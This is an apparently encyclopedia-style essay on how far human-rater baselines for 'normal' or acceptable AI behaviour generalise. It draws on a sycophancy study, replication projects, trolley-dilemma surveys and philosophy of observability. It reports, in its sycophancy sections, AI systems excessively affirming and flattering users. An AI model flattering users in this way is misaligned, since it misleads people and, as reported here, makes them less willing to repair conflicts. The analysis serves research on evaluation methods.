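# Human-rater baselines for normal AI behaviour and how far they generalise

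## What a human-rater baseline is and what it claims

A human-rater baseline is a value or verdict that researchers compute from people's judgments and use as the standard for calling an artificial intelligence (AI) system's outputs normal or acceptable. These people, called raters, may be paid annotators, members of an online forum, clinicians, or students in the researchers' own laboratory. Developers use raters to learn whether a chatbot flatters its users, refuses too many requests or gives offensive answers, because people's judgments are the only answer key for these questions.

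A baseline's rater population is the group the raters came from, such as English-speaking users of one forum. Its target population is the group for which someone claims the baseline holds. This is often far larger, such as all users of a product or people in general. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one group or setting holds in another. The central dispute about human-rater baselines is how much external validity they have when the target population extends beyond the rater population.

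### From judgments to a verdict

Researchers first choose the raters. To save money, they often use whoever is available through a recruitment platform or an existing dataset. They also choose the items to be rated, which may be questions, posts or AI answers, and write instructions that define what the raters should judge. The same person might call an answer harmful when asked "Is this answer harmful?" but still choose it when asked "Which of these two answers do you prefer?"

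Once the judgments are in, the researchers have to combine them. Let $y_{ir}$ be 1 if rater $r$ approves of item $i$ and 0 if not. With $R$ raters per item, the share who approve of item $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} y_{ir}.$$

One common baseline is the average of $p_i$ over all the items. Another is the share of items that a majority of raters approved. The two can differ widely. If 40% of raters approve of each of ten items, the average is 40% but the majority baseline is 0%. Both figures are correct, but only the average gives the chance that a randomly chosen rater approves of a randomly chosen item.

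Finally, the researchers set a threshold for how far an AI system's rate may lie from the human rate before they call the system abnormal. Many treat any statistically significant difference as abnormal. A significance test can show that two rates differ, but not whether the difference matters or which rate is better.

Developers use the same kind of data to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect ratings of a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters favoured. In testing, they compare the model's answers with the raters' judgments without changing the model. A narrow group of raters can therefore influence both how the system behaves and the standard used to judge it. If the same group supplies the data for both stages, the system will tend to meet that standard, and the test will not show that other people would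 have judged differently.

Using different groups at the two stages can produce a conflict. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. Those users had rated answers to their own questions. Bystanders might have rated the same answers lower, and the best-known recent baseline of this type uses bystanders.

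### A worked case: AI systems that affirm their users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. They tested 11 systems: four proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen whose parameters anyone can download. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, on systems that their developers have since replaced. Using three datasets, they checked whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

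| Dataset | Items | Where the human mark comes from | Human endorsement | Mean AI endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended advice questions | 3,027 | Existing answers by forum users and columnists | 39% | 87% |
| Posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole | 2,000 | Forum verdict that the poster was in the wrong | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | No human answers; two assistants checked a sample | none | 47% |

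*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), took its human answers to advice questions from existing sources instead of recruiting a panel. Of the 3,027 questions, 1,847 came from the Reddit forum r/LifeProTips, 983 from r/relationships, 158 from r/advice and 39 from advice columns. For nearly all the forum questions, the researchers used the comment with the most upvotes as the human answer. The raters are therefore mainly forum members who wrote the most upvoted comments, plus ten professional columnists.

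GPT-4o then sorted every answer, human or machine, into one of four classes: it rejects the user's action, endorses it explicitly, endorses it implicitly, or stays neutral. The action endorsement rate leaves out the implicit and neutral answers:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{explicit endorsements}}{\text{explicit endorsements} + \text{rejections}}.$$

Of the 943 human answers that took a clear side, 369 (39.1%) endorsed the action. The AI systems' endorsement rates ranged from 77.2% (Mistral-7B) to 94.3% (DeepSeek-V3), with a mean of 87.4%.

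The *Science* article describes the systems' rate as 48% higher than the human one, but the 48 is a difference in percentage points. The counts in the preprint give rates of 87.4% for the systems and 39.1% for the human answers, a gap of 48.3 points. A relative increase of 48% would put the systems at only about 58%. The Decoder also read the bars in the published figure as points above the human line, from 38 for the lowest system to 55 for the highest. The systems endorsed users' actions 2.2 times as often as the human answers did. The abstract's better-known figure, 49% more often, also seems to be a gap in points, since no relative difference between the published rates is close to 49%.

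The size of the gap depends heavily on leaving out implicit and neutral answers. Cheng and colleagues excluded them because two trained undergraduates, sorting a sample of 800 answers, agreed on only 49% when using all four classes, but on 84% when choosing only between endorsement and rejection. This rule removes over two-thirds of the human answers. Based on the preprint's counts, explicit endorsements make up about 12% of all human answers and, on average, about 25% of all answers from the AI systems. The systems still endorse about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 48 points to 13. By this measure, the researchers found that two systems, Mistral-7B and Qwen, endorsed less often than the humans did.

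The Reddit figure needs a different reading because the researchers' choice of posts fixed the human endorsement rate at 0%. On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 2,000 posts on which the top commenter had found the poster at fault. A post that split its readers 55 to 45 counts the same as one on which everybody agreed. The AI systems cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average when told to give only a verdict, and The Decoder gives a range from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. When the systems could answer freely, the average was 56%.

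These numbers show that the systems often contradict the forum's winning verdict. They do not measure a 51-point gap between AI systems and people, because a new panel of readers, even from the same forum, would very probably clear some of the 2,000 posters too. The selection that makes the human rate zero also removes the disagreement among humans that one would want to compare the systems with.

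Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts "may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population". They add that their studies are in English and their experiments recruited participants in the United States, so the results probably reflect dominant American norms and may not apply to other cultures. They also report that the Reddit result held when they replaced the forum's verdicts with the judgments of online crowdworkers, which is evidence that the finding isn't specific to one forum. But the main text gives neither the crowdworkers' endorsement rate nor their country, and if they were also American, the caveat about American norms still applies.

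In a letter printed in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, objected that highly rated comments and expert answers may not capture how people deal with one another in real life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A friend who hears about a quarrel, for example, has reasons to be kind that a stranger on a forum lacks. Cheng and her co-authors conceded much of this in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They wrote that the right human baseline depends on the social role people expect the AI system to play, and that any single baseline is imperfect because users treat one system as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They defended judgments by third parties with no stake in the conflict as one common and socially meaningful expectation. They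 left open whether a baseline of friends would narrow or widen the gap.

Their defence seems right but limited. Many people do consult a chatbot for an outside opinion, and a chatbot that sides with them far more often than human outsiders do is a poor source of one. But the defence makes the 39% depend on the chatbot's role as an outsider as well as on a particular population, and a reader who sees the figure in a headline won't learn about either.

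Suppose, purely hypothetically, that another population answered the same advice questions and endorsed the user's action in 60% of its clear answers, while the AI systems' answers stayed the same, with a mean of 87.4%. The gap would shrink from 48.3 points to 27.4, and the systems would endorse 1.5 times as often as people instead of 2.2 times. All 11 systems would still be above the human rate, the lowest by 17 points. At a hypothetical human rate of 80%, the mean gap would be 7.4 points, and Mistral-7B, Claude and Gemini would fall below the human rate, so a researcher using that baseline would have to call them slightly too critical. No one has shown that such a population exists. The direction of the finding is therefore fairly robust for an average system, but its size depends on the population that supplied the 39%.

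### Four claims of rising strength

A sentence such as "AI systems affirm users more than humans do" can be read as at least four claims, and each stronger claim needs support that the weaker ones do not.

1. **These raters judged so.** Of 943 clear-cut answers by top-voted commenters and columnists, 369 endorsed the user's action. This is a record of what happened. Only errors in collecting or sorting the answers could make it false.
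2. **Their population would judge so.** Members of these forums in general would endorse at about the same rate. This needs the raters to resemble the group they came from, and here there is room for doubt, because upvotes select. Voters may reward blunt or witty answers over typical ones.
3. **People in general would judge so.** This is a claim of external validity. It needs evidence that the answer would be much the same among people who do not use Reddit, do not write English or live under other norms, and a larger sample from the same forums cannot supply that evidence.
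4. **It is acceptable, or it is not.** Here the claim is about how an AI system ought to behave. Even a perfect census of humanity would not establish it without a further premise, either that common judgment settles what is acceptable or that it is a good guide to it.

Writers easily move from describing a baseline to treating it as a standard. In a footnote to the preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they aim to describe how common endorsement is, not to define ideal behaviour, which they expect to vary across individuals, contexts and cultures. But Stanford's (2026) announcement of the study called the models "overly agreeable", which presupposes a right amount of agreement. The *Science* article refers to AI systems that affirm users "excessively" and proposes that regulators could require pre-release audits using metrics such as these, which would turn a description of some forum users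 into a rule for companies.

The article also gives separate evidence that the behaviour is bad. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received an affirming answer were more convinced they were right (by 25% to 62%) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 10% to 28%) than people who received a critical one. They also rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. Such harm would count against affirming answers regardless of how often humans give them.

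Yet the argument from harm depends on the baseline more than it first appears to. A weaker wish to apologise is a harm if the person owed an apology. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, the premise that the person owed one comes from the Reddit verdicts that the researchers used to choose the scenarios. In the third, participants discussed real conflicts of their own, which no forum had judged. The researchers had instructed the affirming system to treat the user's conduct as justified and the critical system to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user reported. The 10% drop in that experiment is therefore the difference between the effects of two systems whose judgements were fixed in advance. It shows that AI answers can influence people, but it is harder to tell how far the affirming answers moved them away from what they should have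 done. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition for comparison.

### Average, acceptable, healthy

Part of the slide comes from the word "normal", which has at least three senses. In the statistical sense it means average or common, so it is normal for adults in many countries to sleep too little. In the evaluative sense it means acceptable, as when a parent tells a child that hitting people is not normal. In the medical sense it means healthy, as in normal blood pressure, and a doctor will not call a reading healthy just because most patients share it.

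People combine these senses when they judge what is normal. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, compared what people gave as the average, ideal and normal amounts of everyday things, such as hours of television watched in a day. Beliefs about both the average and the ideal influenced what people called normal, which tended to fall between the two. In a further experiment, participants learned about an unfamiliar category and again merged what was common with what was good into a single notion of the normal.

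A rater asked "Is this a normal response?" will probably combine two judgements, how common the response is and how acceptable it is, in proportions that neither the rater nor the researcher knows. Two groups could then give different answers because they disagree about what chatbots usually do, disagree about what chatbots should do, or weigh the two differently. Asking about each separately would at least distinguish the two judgements.

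Medicine distinguishes a reference, which describes how a group is or how it judges, from a standard, which states how things ought to be. The World Health Organization (WHO) moved from a reference to a standard when it changed its child growth charts in 2006. The curves it had recommended until then came from measurements of American children, many of whom had drunk formula milk as infants. A doctor could use them to see how a baby compared with those children, but not whether the baby was growing as it should. Breastfed babies grow in a different pattern, and many healthy ones seemed to fall behind in the later months of their first year.

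*WHO Child Growth Standards* (WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study Group, 2006) presents a different type of growth curve. The group measured about 8,500 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. It included only children whose living conditions did not hold back growth and whose mothers did not smoke and were willing to follow feeding advice, including advice to breastfeed. The curves are meant as a standard, showing how healthy children grow under good conditions wherever they live.

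The group did two things that few builders of AI baselines do. First, it made its value judgment explicit when it selected the children, who were included because they met stated conditions for health, not because they were typical. Second, it tested whether one set of curves could serve different countries. Differences between the six sites accounted for only about 3% of the variation in children's length, against about 70% for differences between individuals within a site, which justified pooling the data. The same result can't be assumed to hold for acceptability judgments (raters' verdicts on whether an output is appropriate, safe, offensive or the like), because bodies may well be more alike across countries than opinions about manners are.

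By these definitions the 39% is a reference, because the researchers did not choose forum users for their wisdom about personal conflicts or check whether the users' advice helped anyone. Researchers could build a standard the way the WHO did, by choosing advisers whose clients demonstrably fared well, but they would have to agree on what counts as faring well, which would bring back the dispute about values.

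### Current practice

Most work on human baselines instead tests whether AI systems can do what people can do. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of large AI models. They argued that the baselines were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons between people and machines. Most of these baselines measure capability. Researchers give people and an AI system the same problems and compare the scores.

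Their criticisms apply with more force to acceptability baselines. When people and an AI system take the same mathematics test, the answer key does not depend on either of them. Unrepresentative test-takers will give a wrong estimate of how well humans do, but they will not change which answers are correct. When the question is whether a reply was appropriate, the raters' judgments are the answer key. A skewed group of raters therefore changes the score of every system later tested against it, and there is no independent answer that would reveal the skew.

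The human part of such a test can be very small even in careful work. For their third dataset, Cheng and colleagues took sentences from a Reddit advice forum and had GPT-4o sort them into 20 categories of potentially harmful action, from deception to petty revenge. The human evidence that a good system should not affirm these actions comes from two trained undergraduate assistants who read 388 of the sentences. They agreed on 85% of them, which is respectable for subjective judgments. One assistant found 85% of the sentences harmful to affirm and the other 97%. This 12-point gap may come from carelessness, an unclear instruction or a real difference in what they consider harmful, and two raters are too few to tell which.

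## The view that a few raters can stand for people in general

Vision scientists often publish results from only two or three people, and those results hold up well. A small sample can represent a large population if it is chosen at random or if everyone is alike in the respect that the researchers measure. With 400 people drawn at random, researchers can estimate a percentage to within about 5 points, whether the population is a city or the whole world, but they rarely choose rater panels this way. If everyone is alike in the relevant respect, it hardly matters whom they choose.

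### Each observer as a replication

Smith and Little (2018) defend small samples on the second ground in *Small is beautiful*. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that Gustav Fechner was the main subject of the experiments behind his law relating physical stimuli to sensations. Both laws have lasted more than a century.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments* presents the usual complaint about small samples, that they miss most real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Smith and Little answer that precision also depends on how many measurements each person provides. Someone who makes hundreds of judgments under controlled conditions supplies enough data for a complete experiment. A study of three such people is therefore three replications, and the researcher can check whether the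 same relationship appears in each.

Smith and Little illustrated this with simulated response times from four people, some of whom showed an effect, with 400 response times per person in each condition. When they analysed each person separately, they detected the effect over 90% of the time in those who had it. When they averaged the four together, including just one person without the effect lowered the detection rate from nearly 100% to about 30%. Studying a few people closely can therefore show differences between them that are lost in an average.

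But it can reveal only the differences that exist among those few. Suppose a share $s$ of the population shows some pattern. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen people all show it is

$$s^n.$$

With three people, this chance is 5% when $s$ is only 37%, so three agreeing observers cannot rule out, at the usual 5% level, that most people are different. To rule out that more than 5% of people are different, a researcher would need 59 randomly chosen observers who all agree.

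Vision scientists can rely on three observers because they have other grounds for assuming that people differ in degree and not in kind. One person may need more contrast than another to see a faint pattern, but both see it better as the contrast rises. Smith and Little acknowledge that vision science benefits from its close link to physiology. Nobody has a comparable account of how people judge whether a chatbot was rude.

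They also say that researchers need more participants to estimate a figure for a population, or when each person can supply only a little data. Both conditions apply to most human-rater baselines. The 39% endorsement rate in the sycophancy study, like any approval rate, is a population estimate. The small-N argument therefore supports claims about a pattern of judgment that individuals share much better than claims about how many people approve of something.

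### How much results vary between samples

If people differ only in degree, the same experiment should give broadly similar results in different places. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments in *Many Labs 2* to see how far this was true. They ran each one on about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

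Eleven of the 28 effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but mostly not by much. The researchers measured this with tau, which estimates how much the true effect varies between samples once chance is removed. Only one effect had a tau above 0.20, which they call moderate variation, and eight more were near or slightly above 0.10, which they call slight. Results differed little between laboratory and online samples, or between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) cultures and those from less WEIRD ones. The researchers concluded that the size of a result depended more on which effect they were studying than on the sample or setting.

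This is evidence against the common assumption among psychologists that most effects depend on many local conditions. But some of the uniformity is uninformative, because an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't vary from place to place. Only one of the 11 effects that varied was close to zero overall. If the other ten were all among the 15 that replicated, then two-thirds of the replicated effects varied detectably. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, argue that this variation matters for failed replications and for theory. Klein and colleagues warn that their 28 effects were not a random or representative selection.

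### One ordering, different cut-offs

Moral judgments resemble acceptability judgments more than most of the tasks in those experiments do. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 people's responses to three sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several lives by ending one. The participants were visitors to the Moral Machine website. Between them they used ten languages, and at least 200 came from each country.

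In each dilemma, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

- **Switch:** a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- **Loop:** the side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the one person's body stops the boxcar.
- **Footbridge:** the bystander can push a large person off a bridge into its path.

In all 42 countries, people approved of the sacrifice most often in Switch (81% on average across countries), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%). Awad and colleagues take this order as a sign of basic cognitive processes that people share across cultures.

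The approval rates themselves differed widely between countries. According to the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five* (2020), 82% of participants in Germany approved of the sacrifice in Switch, against 58% in China. In Footbridge, 66% approved in Vietnam, 49% in Germany and 32% in China. Vietnamese participants approved more often in Footbridge than Chinese participants did in Switch, although in both countries approval was higher in Switch than in Footbridge.

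A simple model shows how people can agree so well on the order and so poorly on the rates. Suppose all raters place outputs on the same scale of badness, and output $i$ has badness $q_i$. Rater $r$ accepts an output if its badness is below a personal limit, $t_r$. The share of population $g$ that accepts output $i$ is then

$$p_{ig} = P_g(t_r > q_i).$$

If people differ in degree and not in kind, they rank outputs the same way but set different limits on what they accept. When output A is worse than output B, everyone who accepts A also accepts B, so A can never have a higher approval rate than B within any one population. But the rates depend on where people set their limits, and two populations may set them very differently.

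A shared ordering therefore supports the claim that output A is worse than output B, but not a shared cut-off for "unacceptable". If a company required majority approval, Footbridge would pass in Vietnam, narrowly fail in Germany and clearly fail in China. If it required 60% instead, Switch would pass in Germany and fail in China. A baseline such as the 39% from forum users is also a cut-off, and another population could set it elsewhere even if it shared the same ordering.

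The ordering also holds only when the same population rates both outputs. A developer who tested one version of a chatbot on Vietnamese raters and another on Chinese raters could easily pick the wrong version.

For comparisons within a population, though, a modest sample can be enough. If the average approval rates are the true ones and different people judge each case, about 35 raters per case would give an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gap between Switch and Footbridge. The 9-point gap between Switch and Loop would need about 345. Many Labs 2 also included these dilemmas, and Awad and colleagues report its results for 19 countries. Approval was higher for Switch than for Loop in 17 of them, and the difference was significant in 11. In the other two countries approval was slightly higher for Loop, but the median sample there was only 39 people per case. With samples that small, Loop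 would come out higher by chance about one time in six even if the true gap were 9 points in favour of Switch, so these two results are weak evidence that anyone ranks the cases differently.

It is harder to know how many AI outputs are like the trolley cases. People can rank those cases without weighing one fault against a different one, because each case adds an objectionable feature to the one before. Loop differs from Switch in that the person's death becomes the means of saving the others, and Footbridge adds physical force as well. Many pairs of AI outputs do require weighing different faults, such as an accurate but rude answer and a polite but vague one. Two people can agree that rudeness and vagueness are both bad and still rank these answers in opposite orders. A small panel's ordering is therefore most likely to generalise when the outputs differ in only one respect, such as the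 same answer with and without an insult.

### Did the same kind of people sign up everywhere?

Samples from many countries might agree because researchers recruited similar people in each. Of the about 20,000 Moral Machine participants who completed a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. The crowdworker check in the sycophancy study has a similar weakness, because it replaced one group of internet users with another.

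Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, make this objection to Many Labs 2. All its participants came through universities or Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 39% were in the United States. They measured each country's cultural distance from the United States using answers to the World Values Survey. The most distant countries score about 0.3, but 91% of the samples came from countries scoring below 0.15. They also simulated projects of the same design in which effects shrank with cultural distance, falling by half or to zero in the most distant countries. The design had low power to detect such differences, so finding few of them is weak evidence that they don't exist.

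The best reply is that recruitment bias can distort approval rates without changing their order. If a website attracts people who are unusually willing to sacrifice one life for five, approval will rise in all three cases, and Switch will still come first. The order would be wrong only if the website attracted people who rank the cases differently from other people.

Other evidence comes from people recruited in different ways. Awad and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, which used large random samples in the United States, China and Russia. It too found more approval in Switch than in Loop, and less approval in China than in the other two countries in all three cases. Eötvös Loránd University's *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others* describes a study of more than 27,000 people in 45 countries, run by a network of researchers. Those participants also found the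 sacrifice much less acceptable when it required physical force.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the Many Labs 2 data with their finer measure of culture. The estimated influence of culture rose slightly, but the original conclusions did not change substantially. This helps the defenders only a little, because a better measure can't make up for the samples' lack of variety.

These replies work fairly well for people who use the internet, which may be enough for a developer interested only in a chatbot's users, but they are weaker for humanity as a whole. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that more than 700 million adults have never attended school. Studies that recruit through universities or online marketplaces are unlikely to reach them. Awad and colleagues note that most people judge accidental wrongs less harshly than intentional ones, but that people in some small-scale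 societies do not make this distinction. An ordering that looks universal in online samples can therefore fail to hold among people those samples miss.

### Stable effects and stable norms

The other objection would apply even if every sample were representative. An experimental effect is a difference between two conditions, whereas a norm of acceptability concerns the level of approval. For example, 20% of people in one country might approve of a chatbot's blunt refusal, and 30% might approve if it adds an apology. In another country the figures might be 60% and 70%. The apology adds 10 points in both places, so a project that compared effects would find no difference between the countries. Yet a majority approves of each reply in the second country but not in the first. Klein and colleagues found uniformity of this kind, which would be compatible with large differences in norms.

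The dilemma study suggests why levels might differ systematically between countries. In the 23 countries with data, approval was higher where people can form new relationships more easily, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues propose that people who can't easily replace their friends avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy, such as approving of the sacrifice. A correlation between countries can't establish this, but if something like it is true, a larger sample from one country would only measure that country's level more precisely.

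Defenders of small panels can reply that developers often only need to compare two conditions, for example to learn whether a new version flatters users more than the old one, or whether an apology makes a refusal more acceptable. If the difference is stable across raters, it answers such questions even if raters disagree about the absolute levels.

A shared ordering would also reduce the number of ratings needed to find each population's cut-off for unacceptable outputs. If a small panel has ranked a set of outputs, and other populations would rank them the same way, a developer can ask each population about a few outputs near the likely cut-off instead of the whole set. On this version of the view, a few raters can stand for people in general in judging which of two outputs is worse, but the developer still has to ask each population which outputs it finds unacceptable.

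## The view that a baseline holds only for the population that produced it

If each population sets its own cut-off for what is acceptable, a baseline holds only for the population that produced it. On this view, anyone who cites a baseline should name that population, writing "this answer is acceptable to US adults" instead of "this answer is acceptable".

Indexing a baseline to the population that produced it doesn't have to mean retreating from science to opinion, though it can look that way. The general scientific term "observable" also depends on a type of observer. Philosophers of science have debated that term for more than forty years, and their arguments show what indexing can and can't do for a baseline.

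### Observable to us

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at "empirically adequate" theories, meaning theories that are true about everything observable. On this view, a scientist can accept a theory about electrons, use it and explain things with it, while staying neutral on whether electrons exist. The view depends on a distinction between the observable and the unobservable.

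According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen offered a rough guide to this line, not a strict definition. If $C$ is a community of observers, the guide amounts to this:

$$x \text{ is observable to } C \iff \text{in some circumstances, } C \text{ would observe } x \text{ if } x \text{ were present.}$$

He uses "observing" to mean perceiving with the unaided senses. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut who travelled there could see them, but electrons are not, because no one could see them from anywhere.

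Van Fraassen himself writes "us" instead of $C$. He calls the human organism "a certain kind of measuring apparatus" (quoted in Votsis, 2025, *Grounded empiricism*) and says its limits set the limits of the observable. Human eyes, for example, respond to wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres. Physicists and biologists have to discover these limits, so philosophers can't settle what is observable by reasoning alone.

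The community includes almost all humans. *Can a Constructive Empiricist Adopt the Concept of Observability?* (Muller, 2004) describes it as all sane human beings with healthy eyes. The index therefore refers to a type of observer, much like the "normal observer" in definitions of colour. Someone has to decide what counts as healthy before anyone can measure what the community sees.

The line between observable and unobservable is also blurred, because some objects are only just visible. Van Fraassen replied that a vague word is still usable if it has clear cases on both sides. Muller adds that when it is unclear whether something is observable, we should stay neutral about it. He compares this to a court that would sooner acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A developer could treat a baseline the same way, and call an output unacceptable to a population only when the share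 who approve is clearly below the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and 48 of 100 raters approve, it is not yet clear whether the population's approval falls below it.

### How a claim can be both relative and objective

A claim can depend on a population and still be a matter of fact. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people. We have to specify which species it is poisonous to, but whether a dog falls ill doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Van Fraassen treats observability the same way. Whether humans would see the moons of Jupiter from close up follows from the physical makeup of the moons and of humans, and researchers can investigate both.

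*Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) gives another example, though for a different purpose. Two people looking at a rainbow from different spots see it in different places, so it can't be an object with one location. But neither is imagining it, because a camera records it too. The angle between the sun, the cloud and the viewer is always 42 degrees, so anyone who knows where a viewer stands can work out where that viewer will see it.

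Bujokas, in *Constructive Empiricism without the Epistemic Community*, reports an objection by Simone Bahrenberg and colleagues that observability can't be an objective property if it depends on who belongs to the community. The objection combines the question of who belongs to the community with the question of what its members can observe. Membership may be partly a matter of choice, but once it is fixed, what the members can observe is not.

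The same reply works for acceptability. Using $p_{ig}$ for the share of population $g$ that approves of output $i$, and $\tau$ for the required share, a developer can define

$$i \text{ is acceptable to } g \iff p_{ig} \geq \tau.$$

The developer chooses $g$ and $\tau$ but not $p_{ig}$. If 58% of a population approves of a reply, anyone who says that most of them reject it is wrong.

"Observable" and "acceptable" depend on a community's members in different ways, though. If one member has sharp enough eyes to see an object, it is observable for everyone, because the others can rely on that member's report. But an output does not become unacceptable to a whole country because it offends one rater. When a community gains members, it can therefore still observe everything it could before, and perhaps more, but the set of outputs it accepts may grow or shrink.

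### Beings with other senses

Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind and science, objected that van Fraassen's line is too arbitrary a basis for deciding which parts of science to believe. Humans can move closer to a distant moon but can't shrink themselves to the size of a virus, and Churchland saw this difference as an accident of what humans can control.

He also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope in place of the left eye, who would see viruses as we see chairs. A human who looks into an electron microscope is in much the same position, yet on van Fraassen's account only the humanoids observe the virus.

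Van Fraassen answered that viruses become observable to us if we count the humanoids as members of our community. Otherwise, he said, the humanoids reliably indicate to us the same things that a human with a microscope does.

Raters may serve either as members of the target population or as predictors of its judgments. Suppose a company asks American annotators whether users in India would find a reply rude. The annotators don't belong to the target population, so their own feelings of offence don't show how that population would react. Their predictions may still be useful if someone has checked them against the judgments of Indian users. Unchecked predictions are weak evidence, even when many annotators agree.

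Van Fraassen's answer also makes membership in the community partly a moral decision. He wrote that people might widen it to include other animals or extraterrestrials by deciding to count them as persons. Votsis finds this inconsistent, because the account began with the limits of human senses and now admits beings whose senses have quite different limits. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of perception, but it matters less for acceptability, where someone has to choose whose judgment counts and indexing a baseline to a population at least makes that choice visible.

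### What agreement between instruments shows

Ian Hacking, another philosopher of science, defended trust in microscopes with the example of a tiny metal grid. A draftsman draws a large grid with a letter in each square, and a technician shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on it. A viewer then sees the same grid and letters through almost any kind of microscope. Hacking thought it absurd to doubt that the small grid exists, because people made it that way and microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles all show it.

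Van Fraassen replied that Hacking assumed the point in dispute by saying that the technician had succeeded in making the small grid. He also denied that agreement between microscopes must have a true explanation. In his view, microscopes may work more like engines that make new things to look at than like windows. Different people can see the same image, as they can a rainbow, and still remain neutral about what lies behind it.

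Votsis thinks this borders on a conspiracy theory. He considers four possible sources of the agreement: the instruments, their calibration, the preparation of the sample, and the sample itself. Calibration can't make a microscope show whatever its operator likes, and different methods of preparation give nearly identical images, which leaves the sample as the source. He proposes that any detector, biological or artificial, deserves trust if it responds alike to similar things and differently to different things, and helps its users predict and act successfully.

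Hacking and Votsis seem to have the stronger argument about grids, but their reasoning applies only partly to rater panels. If panels in ten countries all reject the same insulting reply, that is good evidence that the reply is unacceptable to the populations of all ten. It gives no reason to add that the reply has a further property of unacceptability that the panels detected, because the claim about the ten populations already states the finding.

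Panels are also less independent of one another than microscopes are. Companies commonly train annotators with written guidelines and drop those who fail test questions. Two panels trained this way may agree because they learned the same rules. Unlike calibrating a microscope, which can't make it show letters that aren't there, training can probably make many people call a reply harmful that they would otherwise have accepted.

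Votsis's last condition is even harder to apply, because a rater who calls a reply rude can check that judgement only against how other people react to the reply. The rater has no result comparable to a patient's recovery, which a doctor can use to check whether trusting a microscope was right.

### When the raters change

Rater pools change, as communities do. A company replaces annotators who leave, opens offices abroad or rewrites its instructions. An example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen helps show what such changes do to a standard. He imagines an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. Only she is allowed to dig in the last unexplored patch of ground, and she could also destroy it. If a theory succeeds by fitting everything that anyone has actually observed, she can guarantee its success by destroying the site.

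Rosen used the case to defend van Fraassen. A constructive empiricist wants theories that fit everything observable, including urns that nobody will ever dig up, so destroying the site achieves nothing. In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, Dellsén uses a similar argument against constructive empiricism. Suppose a theory is true about everything a community can observe. If the community's powers of observation improve, the theory must also fit whatever becomes observable, and it may fail. Scientists would then have a reason not to improve them, which seems absurd.

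Dellsén distinguishes two ways the line can move: beings with better senses join the community (epistemic immigration), or existing members improve their own senses (epistemic upgrading). Rater pools change in both ways. A company may recruit annotators from another country, or give its existing annotators a guide to spotting flattery or a tool for checking medical facts.

One reply is that a new line means a new standard, and a theory adequate by the old standard remains adequate by that standard. Similarly, if the rules of chess changed so that stalemate counted as a kind of checkmate, it would be pointless to ask whether a player had become better at "the" game. Dellsén answers that players care about the rules in force at their next tournament. In the same way, a developer cares about the raters who will test the next release, not only those who approved the last one.

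In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, a response to Dellsén's paper of the same main title, Gava (2024) points out that nobody ever knows that a theory is empirically adequate, because it would have to fit every observable event, past and future. Scientists therefore can't act to protect an achievement they don't know they have. Gava adds that Dellsén's argument would count equally against scientific realism, the view that science aims at truth. If a theory might already be true, further tests might be a waste of money, but no realist stops testing for that reason.

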